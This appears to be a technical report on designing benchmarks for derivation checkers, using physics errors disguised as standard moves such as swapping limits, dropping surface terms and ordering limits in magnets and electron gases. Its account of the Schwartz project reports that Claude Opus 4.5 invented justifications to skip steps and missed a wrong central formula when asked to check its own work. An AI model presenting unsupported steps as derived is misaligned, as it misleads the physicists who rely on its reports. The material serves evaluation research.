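# Testing derivation checkers with errors disguised as standard physics moves

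## What a derivation checker does and why physics makes it hard

A derivation in theoretical physics is a chain of steps from stated assumptions to a result, such as an energy level or a scattering rate. Each step is a line that uses what earlier lines established to assert something new. A derivation checker is a person, program or model that reads the derivation and judges whether, and where, it goes wrong. Language models now write derivations, and Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026) point out in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* that an argument a model produces in minutes may take an expert days to check. It therefore matters how good the available checkers are. One way to test a checker is to insert wrong steps (planted errors) into correct derivations and count how many it catches. The test is harder when the planted errors look like ordinary physics. As of December 2026, no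 public benchmark seems to offer this harder version for theoretical physics.

### A wrong formula that looked natural

In the last two weeks of December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a particle theorist at Harvard, guided Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation using only text prompts. He published an account on Anthropic's website about three months later. The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number between 0 and 1 that describes the shape of the spray of particles from an electron–positron collision. The usual approximations break down at C = 3/4, the largest value three particles can reach, and the goal was to correct the prediction there. Schwartz deliberately chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself.

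The model had a 20-page draft after three days. The draft contained many ordinary mistakes, and after a few more days of corrections, Schwartz asked the model to look for more and it found none. But the central formula was still wrong. This factorization formula splits the collision rate into parts that can be calculated separately: one for the violent collision itself, one for each jet of particles, and one for the low-energy radiation. Every later result depended on it. The model had copied it unchanged from a different physical system. Schwartz did not notice the error right away either, because the formula looked natural, and he needed hours to confirm that it was the problem. The model fixed it after a short instruction to derive a new jet function from first principles.

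*Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026), the paper that came out of the project, shows why formulas from neighbouring problems do not transfer. Thrust, another measure of a collision's shape, changes in proportion to small deviations from the symmetric three-jet arrangement. The C-parameter has a critical point at that arrangement, so its first derivatives vanish and the deviations enter only as squares. In a second, related error, the draft stated without derivation that low-energy radiation raises C in proportion to the radiation's energy. Physicists very often assume that a small disturbance has a proportional effect, but here the true dependence is quadratic in the momentum out of the plane of the jets.

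Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini models check the calculations. Agreement among all three was a good sign but no guarantee, since he found a few places where all of them had missed terms.

This is one physicist's account of one project, with a model that is now a year old. In a February 2026 roundup, Anthropic (2026) already described a GPT-5.2 result on gluon scattering as a step beyond it, because the model had found a formula that the human authors had not. Krippendorf and colleagues list a September 2026 OpenAI proof, with a machine-checked version, that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations can blow up in finite time. The Schwartz episode is therefore poor evidence about what current models get wrong. It is useful here because the error was hard for both the model and the expert to see.

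### Who or what does the checking

*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines the checker's task for mathematics, and the definition also suits physics. The checker receives a problem and a solution divided into steps numbered from 0 to n − 1. It returns the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is right. Identifying that step, rather than only detecting that the solution contains an error, is called localization. The checker looks for the first wrong step because later steps may follow correctly from it.

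Human experts are the oldest and slowest kind of checker. They know which conditions usually hold in their field and which cross-checks to try. Schwartz used that knowledge to get from a vague suspicion to a diagnosis.

A process reward model is a language model trained to score each step of a solution, given the problem and the steps before it. An outcome reward scores only the final answer. The model in *ScalePRM* (2025) labels each step correct or incorrect and gives a yes or no at the end; one variant writes a rationale before each verdict. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls such models generative if they write before they judge. *VeriGate* (2026) cautions that process reward models are learned, so they can be biased or miscalibrated.

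A critic model is a general language model prompted to examine a solution and report errors. Needing no special training is a considerable advantage. Zhou and colleagues note that one family of process reward models took 860,000 training examples, and that newer general models already outperform much larger specialised ones.

Computer algebra systems expand, differentiate, integrate and compare expressions by fixed rules. They can determine whether one line equals the next, but the user must judge whether a parameter that the author called small is small in the system under study. Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) write in *Formalization of QFT* that physicists can use computer algebra systems productively after a few days' practice, whereas proof assistants take months to learn. They also found that the long algebraic calculations typical of theoretical physics are hard to put into a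 proof assistant.

A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if each line follows logically from stated definitions and hypotheses. Krippendorf and colleagues separate three questions: whether the proof establishes the formal statement, whether that statement expresses the intended physics, and whether the assumptions suit the physical system. A proof assistant can check only the first, so physicists have to judge the other two.

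Even the first answer can be valuable. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) tried to add a standard result to a physics library and found that it was false. The result, from a widely cited 2006 paper by Maniatis and colleagues, was a test for whether the potential energy in a model with two Higgs fields is bounded from below. Along a direction k the potential has the form K·J₂(k) + K²·J₄(k), where K > 0 measures the size of the fields. The test required, for every direction, either that J₄ be positive or that J₄ be zero and J₂ not negative. This guarantees a lower bound along each direction, but not a single lower bound for all directions. In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². For directions on the unit circle with k₂ negative, the lowest value along the direction is −(1 + k₁)/(4(1 − k₁)), which falls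 without limit as k₁ approaches 1.

Physicists had cited the paper for twenty years, and Tooby-Smith saw no sign in the literature that anyone doubted the theorem. He expects little practical damage, since the error affects only borderline potentials. Still, going from "the potential has a lower bound in each direction" to "the potential has a lower bound" is the kind of step that readers accept without checking.

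### Why physicists accept unproved steps

Most physics derivations would fail in a proof assistant as written, mostly by design. Physicists take shortcuts without proof because the conditions that make them safe usually hold. Such a shortcut is a standard move, and its validity condition is what must be true for it to give the right result. Swapping a limit with an integral and dropping a boundary term are both standard moves. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?*, give the example of perturbation theory, where a one-line formula estimates how a weak disturbance shifts an energy level. The formula works only if the disturbance is much weaker than the spacing between levels. They warn that a language model may apply it without checking or mentioning this condition.

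The physicist Paul Dirac's delta function shows how a move can be improper but safe. The function is zero everywhere except at one point, where it is infinite, and its total area is 1. No ordinary function behaves like this, and the mathematician John von Neumann refused to build quantum mechanics on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Theory and Mathematical Rigor* (2004) sets out Dirac's defence. He argued that the function leads to no contradiction if one follows the rules, in particular keeping it under an integral sign and never using its value at a point. He also argued that one could always replace it with a proper expression, though the argument would be clumsier.

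Physicists use the rule that integrating δ(x)f(x) gives f(0), which holds when f is smooth. If f is itself a delta function, the same step gives δ(0), which usually has no meaning. But textbook derivations of scattering rates square a delta function and interpret the leftover δ(0) as the duration of the experiment, because they treat an endless experiment as the limit of a long one. A checker that has memorised the rule will reject those derivations, but one that has learned to accept the textbook step may also accept it where no such limit justifies it.

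*Is Mathematical Rigor Necessary In Physics?* (Davey, 2001) argues that physicists are entitled to use undefined concepts as long as they restrict the arguments in which the concepts appear. *On the Tension Between Physics and Mathematics* (Rédei, 2020) calls this practice "disciplined sloppiness" and explains it partly by the fact that physics often needs mathematics that nobody has worked out yet. Rédei quotes a 1928 paper in which Hilbert, von Neumann and Nordheim admit that "one is never certain whether the operations involved are really admissible". But he also finds that physicists seldom want the precision once it is available, because experiment advances physics more than proof does.

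Physicists can tolerate this sloppiness mostly because their results have support from outside the derivation. *Axioms for physical reasoning* (Douglas, 2026) lists the reasons physicists trust an unproved result: the reasoning is coherent, independent routes lead to the same quantity, and the result eventually accounts for experiment. A new derivation from a model may have only the first of these. Douglas's remedy is to write the physical assumptions into Lean as named hypotheses and have the program verify what follows from them. This still leaves a physicist to judge whether the hypotheses are true, but reduces the task to a short list.

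### Too lenient and too strict

Physics derivations are hard to check because papers are full of justification gaps, which are true steps given without a reason. For example, a derivation may drop a boundary term without comment whether or not the term vanishes, so a checker can't judge the step by the missing comment. A lenient checker accepts the step because it recognises the move. If the term doesn't vanish, the checker has let a flawed derivation through, which is a miss. A strict checker objects because no justification is given, and raises a false alarm when the step is valid. Neither checks how the fields behave at the boundary, which determines whether the term vanishes.

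Zhou and colleagues observed both failures in mathematics and call them under-critical and over-critical. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions in which human annotators marked the first error. In one under-critical case, the model accepted a line that simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, when the right answer is x + 59. Its written checks in under-critical cases tended to repeat the faulty step without recalculating it. In an over-critical case, it rejected a correct statement about a rectangle of 4 by 5 yards by quibbling over which side was which. Its false alarms generally treated matters of style as errors of reasoning.

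They then showed that the model's strictness can be turned up or down. They took its internal activations just before it correctly rejected a wrong step, subtracted the activations just before it wrongly accepted one, and added the difference while the model checked new solutions. The model caught more errors but also certified fewer correct solutions. Subtracting the difference had the opposite effect. So a checker can catch more errors just by objecting more often, without understanding anything better.

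The over-critical model in these examples found fault where there was little to object to. In physics, a strict checker can legitimately object every few lines, so false alarms should be a bigger problem there, though this is an expectation and not a measured result. Schwartz told Claude not to use phrases such as "this becomes" and "for consistency" to skip steps, and to either show the calculation or admit that it didn't know. This makes sense for a model caught inventing justifications, but a checker that applied the same rule to published physics would reject a lot of sound work.

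### Why sign flips are the wrong test

The easiest error to plant is a flipped sign or a lost factor of two. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, objects that a checker can find such errors by testing whether the algebra is consistent, without understanding the physics. A test built from these errors will therefore not expose a lenient checker that redoes the algebra but trusts every familiar move. If the test's sound derivations contain only arithmetic and fully written-out algebra, it will also not expose a strict checker that rejects standard moves by mistake, because there are none to reject.

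Abram recommends planting errors that are algebraically self-consistent but physically wrong, such as a formula applied outside its domain of validity. Douglas gives another reason to prefer them. Because software can catch bad algebra automatically, he thinks the typical error in AI-written derivations is an invented assumption or a dropped subtlety that the text presents as derived. He gives no count, and Schwartz's project did produce plenty of stray factors of two, so tests of algebra still have some use, though they measure something else. This report focuses on disguised errors, which have the form and wording of a standard move but break its validity condition.

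The wording of the request also matters. Abram distinguishes telling a system that a paper contains an error from asking it to review the paper for correctness. A checker told that there is an error only has to find it, while one asked for a review must also decide whether to object at all. This is the decision a working physicist needs help with, and a checker that raises a false alarm has made it wrongly.

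A benchmark for derivation checkers should measure whether a checker rejects a standard move when its validity condition fails and accepts the same move, in nearly the same words, when the condition holds.

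## Swapping limits, integrals and derivatives

Swapping a limit with an integral is a good first case because the validity condition fits on one line. It is also easy to write a matched pair of nearly identical derivations, one where the swap is valid and one where it is not.

### Moving a limit inside an integral

Many integrals in physics contain a small quantity ε, such as a damping rate, that the author means to send to zero. Strictly, this means doing the integral for each ε and then taking the limit of the results. Setting ε to zero first and then integrating is usually far easier.

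The standard guarantee that both orders agree is Henri Lebesgue's dominated convergence theorem. In plain words, the swap is safe if one curve, the same for every ε, lies on or above the absolute value of the integrand everywhere and has a finite area under it. In symbols, let f_ε(x) tend to f(x) as ε → 0 for every x, except perhaps at isolated points. If some function g satisfies

|f_ε(x)| ≤ g(x) for every ε, with ∫ g(x) dx finite,

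then

lim ∫ f_ε(x) dx = ∫ f(x) dx.

The function f_ε(x) = ε/(x² + ε²) has a peak at x = 0 with height 1/ε and a width of about ε. Substituting x = εu turns its integral over all x into ∫ du/(1 + u²), which equals π for every ε above 0. But at any fixed x other than 0, the integrand tends to 0 as ε → 0. A physicist might write "the integrand vanishes as ε → 0, so the integral does too" and get 0 instead of π. No integrable bound g exists here, because the integrand at a given x reaches 1/(2|x|) when ε = |x|. So g would have to be at least that large, and the area under 1/(2|x|) is infinite. As ε → 0, the area under f_ε concentrates at x = 0, which is why physicists use this function as a stand-in for π times Dirac's delta function.

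The matching valid example is the integral of exp(−εx²)/(1 + x²) over all x. For ε ≥ 0 the exponential never exceeds 1, so g(x) = 1/(1 + x²) bounds the integrand. Since g integrates to π, which is finite, we can set ε to zero inside the integral and get the correct limit, π.

An even closer twin keeps the first integrand and changes only the range. The integral of ε/(x² + ε²) from 1 to infinity is arctan ε, which tends to 0 as ε does. For ε below 1, the bound 1/x² works because the range excludes the peak. The physicist's sentence is correct word for word in this case, and a checker can distinguish the two cases only by the limits of integration.

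| ε | ε/(x² + ε²), all x | ε/(x² + ε²), from 1 to ∞ | exp(−εx²)/(1 + x²), all x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1416 | 0.0997 | 2.273 |
| 0.01 | 3.1416 | 0.0100 | 2.816 |
| 0.0001 | 3.1416 | 0.0001 | 3.106 |
| Limit taken inside | 0 | 0 | 3.1416 |

These numbers can serve as a certificate, an independent calculation that shows whether a step is right. But the last column converges slowly. At ε = 0.01 it is still 10% short of π, so someone who tried only that value could reject a valid step. One has to follow the trend over several values of ε.

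The first column can go wrong in a worse way if the sample points are too far apart. Suppose a program sums the integrand at points 0.01 apart, with ε = 10⁻⁶. If the nearest points are at x = ±0.005, the program misses the peak and returns about 0.001, which seems to confirm the wrong answer. If one point is at x = 0, it returns about 10,000. The spacing has to be small compared with ε, or the program has to integrate over u instead of x.

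Another example that matters for labelling such steps is ε·exp(−ε|x|), which has area 2 for every ε > 0. Its largest value is ε, so it tends to zero uniformly as ε → 0, while its area spreads out to infinity rather than concentrating in a peak. "The integrand tends to zero uniformly" therefore sounds like a valid reason to swap the limit and the integral, but it is not sufficient on an infinite range.

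Dominated convergence is sufficient for swapping a limit and an integral, but not necessary. Consider a block of height 1/n on the interval from n to n + 1. Its area, 1/n, tends to 0 as n grows, and taking the limit inside the integral also gives 0. Yet any curve above all the blocks has an area of at least 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. A checker that rejects every swap without an integrable dominating function would therefore raise a false alarm here. A missing bound is a reason to calculate further, and an item's label should depend on whether the two orders give the same value.

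### Moving a derivative inside an integral

A derivative is a limit of the change in a function divided by the change in its argument, so the dominated convergence theorem also covers swapping a derivative with an integral. The derivative of ∫ f(x, a) dx with respect to a equals ∫ ∂f/∂a dx if |∂f/∂a| ≤ g(x) for all a near the value of interest, where g does not depend on a and has a finite integral.

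Physicists often differentiate under an integral sign when the conditions for doing so fail, and they often still get the right answer. The integral of sin(ax)/x over all x is π for every positive a and −π for every negative a, so its derivative with respect to a is 0 except at a = 0. Differentiating under the integral sign instead gives the integral of cos(ax), which does not converge. The usual repair is to multiply the integrand by exp(−η|x|), which makes the integral equal to 2η/(a² + η²), and then let η go to zero. For any nonzero a, this gives 0, the correct derivative. At a = 0 the expression grows without limit, because the original integral jumps there.

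So "we insert a convergence factor and remove it at the end" is fine in a derivation that stays at positive a. It becomes a disguised error if a later step integrates over a range of a that includes a = 0 but still uses the value 0 throughout. That step loses the whole jump of 2π. Evaluating the original integral at a = −1 and a = 1 reveals the loss.

### Spontaneous magnetization

In the examples so far, one order of operations is right and the other is a mistake. In much of physics, both orders are meaningful, and the derivation has to use the one that fits the problem being solved.

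An iron magnet stays magnetized after the external field is gone. The standard simple model of this is the Ising model, a lattice of N spins that each point up or down and have lower energy when aligned with their neighbours. Below a critical temperature T_c most spins align. Let m₀ be the average magnetization per spin in the aligned state, and let h be a small external field pointing up.

A finite lattice below T_c spends nearly all its time in one of two states, mostly up or mostly down. Their energies in the field are −N m₀ h and +N m₀ h. Weighting each state by the usual factor exp(−energy/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature, gives the average

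m = m₀ tanh(N m₀ h / kT).

Borgs and Kotecký's *Surface Induced Finite Size Effects for First Order Phase Transitions* reviews this argument and proves a version of it for low temperatures, including corrections from the surface of the sample. Pelissetto and Vicari's *Dynamic finite-size scaling at first-order transitions* (2017) uses the same formula for a square lattice of side L, where N = L².

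If N goes to infinity first, at a fixed positive h, the tanh becomes 1 and m = m₀, which stays the same when h then goes to zero. If h goes to zero first, the tanh is 0 for every N, so it remains 0 as N goes to infinity. Brauner (2024) writes in *Effective Field Theory for Spontaneously Broken Symmetry* that it is very important to take the infinite-volume limit first, because the other order removes every quantity that could reveal the broken symmetry.

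The formula also shows that m tends to m₀ exactly when the product Nh grows without limit. *Ordering in statistical systems on the way to the thermodynamic limit* (2025) notes that the field may vanish almost as fast as the system grows, as long as it vanishes a little more slowly. With h = 1/√N, for instance, Nh = √N, so m tends to m₀. With h = c/N, m tends to m₀ tanh(m₀c/kT), which can be anything between 0 and m₀ depending on the constant c.

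At T = 0.9 T_c, the exact expression that Pelissetto and Vicari quote for the square lattice gives m₀ = 0.896. The table illustrates the competition with values of m from the tanh formula, where h is in units of the coupling between neighbouring spins.

| h | L = 100 | L = 1,000 | L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.896 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.039 | 0.896 | 0.896 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.0004 | 0.039 | 0.896 |
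| 10⁻⁹ | 0.000004 | 0.0004 | 0.039 |

The values approach 0.896 going right along any row and 0 going down any column. For a real sample, the first order of limits is relevant. With 10²² spins at room temperature, each with the magnetic moment of one electron, the crossover occurs at a field of roughly 5 × 10⁻²⁰ tesla, about fifteen orders of magnitude below the Earth's field.

A physicist who takes the limits in the wrong order might write, "The field only serves to pick a direction, so we set h = 0 and then take N to infinity." This is harmless above T_c. *Emergent electrostatics in planar XY spin models* (2024) points out that the infinite-size limit is not singular at high temperature, and both orders give zero magnetization. To make the swap invalid, an item writer only has to lower the temperature below T_c and leave the sentence unchanged.

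The sentence can also be right below T_c if the derivation is meant to find a different quantity. Borgs and Kotecký show that the average of any local quantity A follows the same tanh curve, running between its values A₋ and A₊ in the two states. These values differ in sign for the magnetization, but for the interaction energy of two neighbouring spins they are equal by symmetry, so the tanh drops out and the order of limits doesn't matter. A checker that has learned "never set the field to zero first in an ordered magnet" will wrongly flag a correct calculation of this energy. Zero is also the correct long-time average magnetization of a finite magnet in no field. An item therefore has to specify which quantity the derivation is meant to find.

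The same error can appear as a swapped derivative. Magnetization is minus the derivative of the free energy per spin with respect to h. Up to a term independent of h, the two-state argument gives this free energy as −(kT/N) ln[2 cosh(N m₀ h / kT)]. It is smooth for every finite N, with zero slope at h = 0. As N grows, it tends to −m₀|h|, which has a corner at h = 0. Differentiating first and then taking the limit gives 0 there, but the limiting curve has slope +m₀ for h < 0 and −m₀ for h > 0. The derivative and the limit can be swapped if the derivatives converge uniformly around the point, meaning at a common rate. Here they don't, because the slope changes over a range of h that shrinks like 1/N. The swap is valid at any fixed nonzero h.

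A simulation can give the wrong average if it is too short for the lattice to flip. In Pelissetto and Vicari's runs, all the spins started out pointing down, and the whole lattice had to flip many times before the average settled at the value in the formula. The time between flips grows roughly like exp(σL), with σ about 0.379 at 0.9 T_c. This factor is about 2,000 for L = 20 and about 3 × 10¹⁶ for L = 100, so in a zero-field simulation the larger lattice would never flip, and the simulation would give a magnetization of −m₀ where the true average is 0. Small lattices provide a better check. Pelissetto and Vicari found that results for lattices of different sizes fell on one curve when they kept hL² fixed and measured time in units of the flipping time. The zero-field average can also be checked without a computer, because reversing every spin leaves the energy unchanged and so the magnetization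 must average to zero on any finite lattice.

### The density response of an electron gas

In the second physical case, the two small quantities are the frequency ω and wavenumber q (2π divided by the wavelength) of the same disturbance, a weak electric potential that ripples through a gas of electrons. The density response χ₀(q, ω) is the resulting change in electron density per unit of potential energy, ignoring interactions between the electrons. In three dimensions physicists call it the Lindhard function.

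Maslov, in the lecture notes *Fundamental aspects of electron correlations and quantum transport in one-dimensional systems*, derives its form at long wavelengths. In any number of dimensions it depends on ω and q only through the ratio s = ω/(v_F q), where v_F is the speed of the fastest electrons in the cold gas. In one dimension the result is especially short:

χ₀ = ν/(s² − 1),

where ν is the density of states, the number of electron states per unit of energy at the top of the filled range. If ω goes to zero first, s is 0 and χ₀ = −ν, however small q then becomes. This is the static limit. If q goes to zero first, s is infinite and χ₀ = 0, however small ω then becomes. This is the uniform limit. The point ω = q = 0 has no value of its own.

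Both answers make physical sense. When s is small, the electrons cross many wavelengths during one oscillation, so they have time to move from the hills of the potential to its valleys. *Dielectric response of electrons with strong local correlations and long-ranged Coulomb interactions* (2021) identifies the static limit, up to constants, with dn/dμ, the rate at which the density n changes with the chemical potential μ (the energy needed to add an electron). When s is large, the potential reverses before the electrons can move far. At exactly q = 0, the potential is the same everywhere, so it has no valleys. *Dynamical susceptibility near a long-wavelength critical point with a nonconserved order parameter* (2017) traces the zero to conservation, because free electrons do not scatter and so the number moving in each direction cannot change.

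The claim "at long wavelengths the response reduces to minus the density of states" holds only when ω is much smaller than v_F q. It is valid when calculating how the gas screens a fixed charge, because ω is 0. In a calculation of plasma oscillations, it is a disguised error, because the whole gas oscillates at a high frequency.

In the simplest theory of the interacting gas, one divides χ₀ by 1 − v(q)χ₀, where v(q) is the Coulomb repulsion, proportional to 1/q² in three dimensions (Svensson, Vorberger and colleagues, 2026, *The quadratic density response function for non-interacting fermions at arbitrary temperature*). An oscillation can sustain itself where this denominator is zero. With χ₀ = −ν, the denominator is 1 + v(q)ν, which is always positive, so the plasma oscillation disappears from the theory.

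Replacing −ν by the uniform limit, 0, doesn't help, because the denominator is then 1 and the oscillation is still missing. The correct step keeps the first nonzero term at small q, nq²/(mω²) for electrons of mass m. The q² cancels the 1/q² in the Coulomb repulsion, and the denominator vanishes at the plasma frequency. An item writer can therefore plant either of two errors at this line, using the wrong order of limits or using the right order but taking the limit too early.

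Putting the actual frequency and wavelength into the formula checks the step numerically. In one dimension, χ₀ is −1.0001ν at s = 0.01 and +0.0001ν at s = 100. Reducing ω and q by the same factor changes neither value, so a checker who only confirms that both are small can't tell whether the step is valid.

Svensson and colleagues found the same problem in the quadratic response, the part of the density change that grows with the square of the potential. Setting the frequencies to zero first gives a finite limit at long wavelengths. For a cold gas of electrons with a single spin direction, this limit is k_F³/(16π²E_F²), where k_F and E_F are the wavenumber and energy at the top of the filled range. The response should equal half the second derivative of n with respect to μ, and since n grows as μ^(3/2), differentiating twice gives the same expression. Setting one wavenumber to zero first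 makes the terms cancel at every order in the frequency, so the response is zero.

Their calculation also contains a limit that one cannot take term by term. The static quadratic response is a sum of three terms, two of which diverge with opposite signs as one wavenumber goes to zero. The infinite parts cancel, so the sum stays finite. "We take the limit of each term" is a routine line, valid when every term has a finite limit. Here it would give infinity minus infinity, and a derivation that then discarded both divergent terms would also lose the finite remainder of their sum.

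Svensson and colleagues have released code that evaluates the quadratic response in less than half a millisecond, so checking such a step takes little compute. Checking it with a full simulation requires more care. A static ripple in the potential shifts the average density slightly at second order, but the shift appears only if the simulation holds the chemical potential fixed and lets electrons enter and leave. With a fixed number of electrons, the average density cannot change, so the simulation returns zero and seems to confirm the wrong order of limits.

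## Dropping surface terms and other moves with hidden conditions

Integration by parts moves a derivative from one factor of a product to the other. For two functions u and v on the interval from x₁ to x₂,

∫ u v′ dx = [u v] − ∫ u′ v dx,

where a prime marks a derivative and the bracket is the value of uv at x₂ minus its value at x₁. The bracket is the surface term. In three dimensions it becomes an integral over the surface enclosing the region, hence the name. Physicists drop it so routinely that many papers write only "integrating by parts" and flip the sign.

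Dropping a surface term is usually correct, because wave functions vanish at hard walls and fields decay far from their sources. But the whole product in the term must vanish when integrated over the surface, and the common justification mentions only one factor or ignores how large the surface is.

Electrostatics provides both a valid and an invalid example of dropping a surface term. The energy of a charge distribution is (ε₀/2)∫E² over all space, and integrating by parts turns it into ½∫ρφ, where ρ is the charge density and φ the potential. The surface term contains φE, which falls like 1/r³ at distance r, while the area of a sphere grows like r², so the term vanishes at infinity. The integral of the divergence of E over all space, however, is entirely a surface term. E also vanishes at infinity, but only like 1/r², so the growing area exactly compensates and the integral equals the total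 charge divided by ε₀. Dropping this term "because the field vanishes at infinity" would therefore imply that the total charge is zero.

A step can be correct even when the reason given for it is wrong. In *Mathematical surprises and Dirac's formalism in quantum mechanics*, Gieres points out that a wave function on an infinite line can have a finite total probability without vanishing at infinity, although quantum mechanics textbooks often argue otherwise. One example is a row of triangular spikes of height 1 centred at x = 2, 3, 4 and so on, where the spike at x = n is 2/n² wide. The area under the square of this function is finite, but the function does not tend to zero. The surface term still vanishes when the momentum operator acts on a legitimate wave function, because the function and its derivative must then both be square-integrable, and such functions do go to zero at infinity. An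 item writer who uses this step has to decide whether the checker is judging the step or the reason given for it.

(Gieres's other example, x² exp(−x⁸ sin²x), contains a slip. Near each large multiple of π its square has an area of about 1.25, so the total is infinite. With x in front instead of x², the example works.)

### A particle in a box

A particle of mass m moves freely between hard walls at x = −a/2 and x = a/2, so its wave function ψ is zero at both. Between the walls the energy operator H acts as −(ħ²/2m) d²/dx². Suppose the particle is in the state

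ψ = √(30/a⁵) (a²/4 − x²),

an upside-down parabola whose prefactor makes the total probability 1. Bonneau, Faraut and Valent (1999), in *Self-adjoint extensions of operators and the teaching of quantum mechanics*, use this state to show how a careful student can run into a contradiction. Gieres has the same paradox in a well of width 2a.

Applying H once gives a constant, Hψ = (ħ²/m)√(30/a⁵). The average energy is therefore ⟨H⟩ = ∫ψ Hψ dx = 5ħ²/(ma²). To find the spread of energies one also needs ⟨H²⟩, and a derivation might go like this:

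1. ⟨H²⟩ = ∫(Hψ)² dx = (ħ⁴/4m²) ∫ψ″ψ″ dx.
2. We integrate by parts twice. The surface terms vanish because ψ vanishes at the walls, so ⟨H²⟩ = (ħ⁴/4m²) ∫ψ ψ⁽⁴⁾ dx, where ψ⁽⁴⁾ is the fourth derivative.
3. ψ is quadratic in x, so ψ⁽⁴⁾ = 0 and ⟨H²⟩ = 0.

The variance of the energy is ⟨H²⟩ − ⟨H⟩², which would now be −25ħ⁴/(m²a⁴). A variance is an average of squares and can't be negative, so something is wrong. Step 1 is fine, and the algebra in step 3 is fine. Written out, step 2 is

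∫ψ″ψ″ dx = [ψ′ψ″] − [ψψ‴] + ∫ψψ⁽⁴⁾ dx.

The second bracket contains ψ and vanishes as promised. The first contains only derivatives of ψ. Since ψ′ = −2x√(30/a⁵) and ψ″ = −2√(30/a⁵), their product is 120x/a⁵, and the difference between its values at the two walls is 120/a⁴. Multiplying by ħ⁴/4m² gives

⟨H²⟩ = 30ħ⁴/(m²a⁴).

The discarded term was the entire answer. The true variance is 30 − 25 = 5 in units of ħ⁴/(m²a⁴).

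A sum over energy levels confirms this without any integration by parts. The levels are E_k = π²ħ²k²/(2ma²) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. By symmetry the parabola contains only odd k, with probabilities 960/(π⁶k⁶). Hence

⟨H²⟩ = Σ p_k E_k² = (240/π²)(1 + 1/9 + 1/25 + …) ħ⁴/(m²a⁴),

and since the series adds up to π²/8, the result is again 30. The lowest level alone gives 24.3, and every further term is positive, so one term is enough to rule out zero. Confirming 30 takes longer. Ten terms give 29.4 and a hundred give 29.9, because rare high-energy outcomes contribute a lot. The lowest level has a probability of 99.86%, and the other 0.14% supplies nearly a fifth of ⟨H²⟩.

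Computer algebra can mislead here. A program asked to evaluate ∫ψψ⁽⁴⁾ dx between the walls will correctly return 0, which seems to confirm step 3. As Gieres remarks, the integral is evaluated properly but it isn't ⟨H²⟩. A grid calculation does better. Dividing the box into 100 intervals and representing H as a matrix that sets the function to zero at the walls gives 29.7, even if the program applies the matrix twice to ψ. In the second application, Hψ jumps from a constant to zero at the walls, which produces large values at the two outermost grid points. These values supply the surface term.

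Bonneau and colleagues explain the paradox through the operator's domain, the set of functions on which it may act. One may move H from one factor to the other if both functions vanish at the walls. The first move is legitimate because ψ vanishes there, but the second is not, because Hψ is a nonzero constant. Gieres derives the domain of H² for this box, which requires both ψ and ψ″ to be zero at the walls. He traces most of the contradictions he collects to physicists ignoring domains, and *On a paradox in quantum mechanics and its resolution* (2023) explains a related paradox the same way.

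This condition also supplies the valid twin. Each energy eigenstate is a sine or cosine that vanishes at the walls, and its second derivative vanishes there too because it is a multiple of the eigenstate. The same is true of any finite sum of eigenstates. The k = 1 and k = 3 parts of the parabola account for 99.992% of the probability, and on a plot their sum would be hard to tell apart from the full parabola. For this two-term state, though, step 2 is correct word for word, and ∫ψψ⁽⁴⁾ dx gives the true value of about 27.0. Adding more terms brings the result toward 30, but one can't take the fourth derivative of the infinite sum term by term, which is a swap of limits like those in the previous section.

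A checker that has learned Gieres's domain condition could still raise a false alarm. Squaring the bracket in the wave function gives ψ = √(630/a⁹)(a²/4 − x²)². This state lies outside the domain of H² because ψ″ does not vanish at the walls. But ψ′ does vanish there, so the product ψ′ψ″ is zero and dropping the surface terms gives the correct value, 126ħ⁴/(m²a⁴). Calculating ∫(Hψ)² dx directly gives the same result. The safest rule for labelling is to evaluate the surface terms.

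The same error can occur with periodic functions. Let φ be an angle from 0 to 2π and L = (ħ/i) d/dφ the angular momentum. For any state, Lφ − φL should average to ħ/i. In a state with definite angular momentum mħ, however, moving L onto the left-hand factor gives mħ⟨φ⟩ − mħ⟨φ⟩ = 0. This step drops a surface term containing φ|ψ|², which rises from 0 to 1 around the circle and supplies the missing ħ/i. The usual justification for dropping the term is that the wave function is periodic, but φ|ψ|² is not. If sin φ replaces φ in the derivation, the product is periodic and the surface term does cancel. Gieres shows that the same error also leads to an uncertainty relation between angle and angular momentum, ΔL Δφ ≥ ħ/2, that states with definite L violate.

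### Three research cases

A student can repair the box example in a line. In research, deciding whether a surface term matters has sometimes meant finding new physics.

General relativity is one such case. Physicists derive Einstein's equations from an action, a single number assigned to each possible spacetime, by requiring that small changes of the metric (the field that fixes distances and times) leave the action unchanged. The standard choice, the Einstein–Hilbert action, is the integral of the curvature R over spacetime. *Introduction to black hole thermodynamics* (2025) varies this action and gets Einstein's equations plus a surface term. Physicists can ignore the term, and usually do, if spacetime becomes flat far away and the metric and its derivatives decay fast enough, but they generally can't ignore it in a region with a boundary.

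The reason is that R contains second derivatives. The same effect appears for a free particle with position q(t) and unit mass, whose usual action is the integral of ½q̇², where a dot is a time derivative. The integral of −½qq̈ gives the same equation of motion, since the two differ by a surface term. But varying the second version leaves −½q δq̇ at the endpoints even when q is fixed there, so no path makes the action stationary unless the velocities are fixed as well. Adding ½qq̇ at the endpoints cancels the leftover term. In gravity, the Gibbons–Hawking–York term, which measures how the boundary bends within spacetime, does the same. *Boundary terms of the Einstein-Hilbert action* (2016) notes that this choice of boundary term isn't unique, and that in four dimensions no extra term is necessary if one fixes the momentum conjugate to the boundary metric instead of the metric. A test item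 therefore has to state what the derivation holds fixed, since that determines whether one may drop the term.

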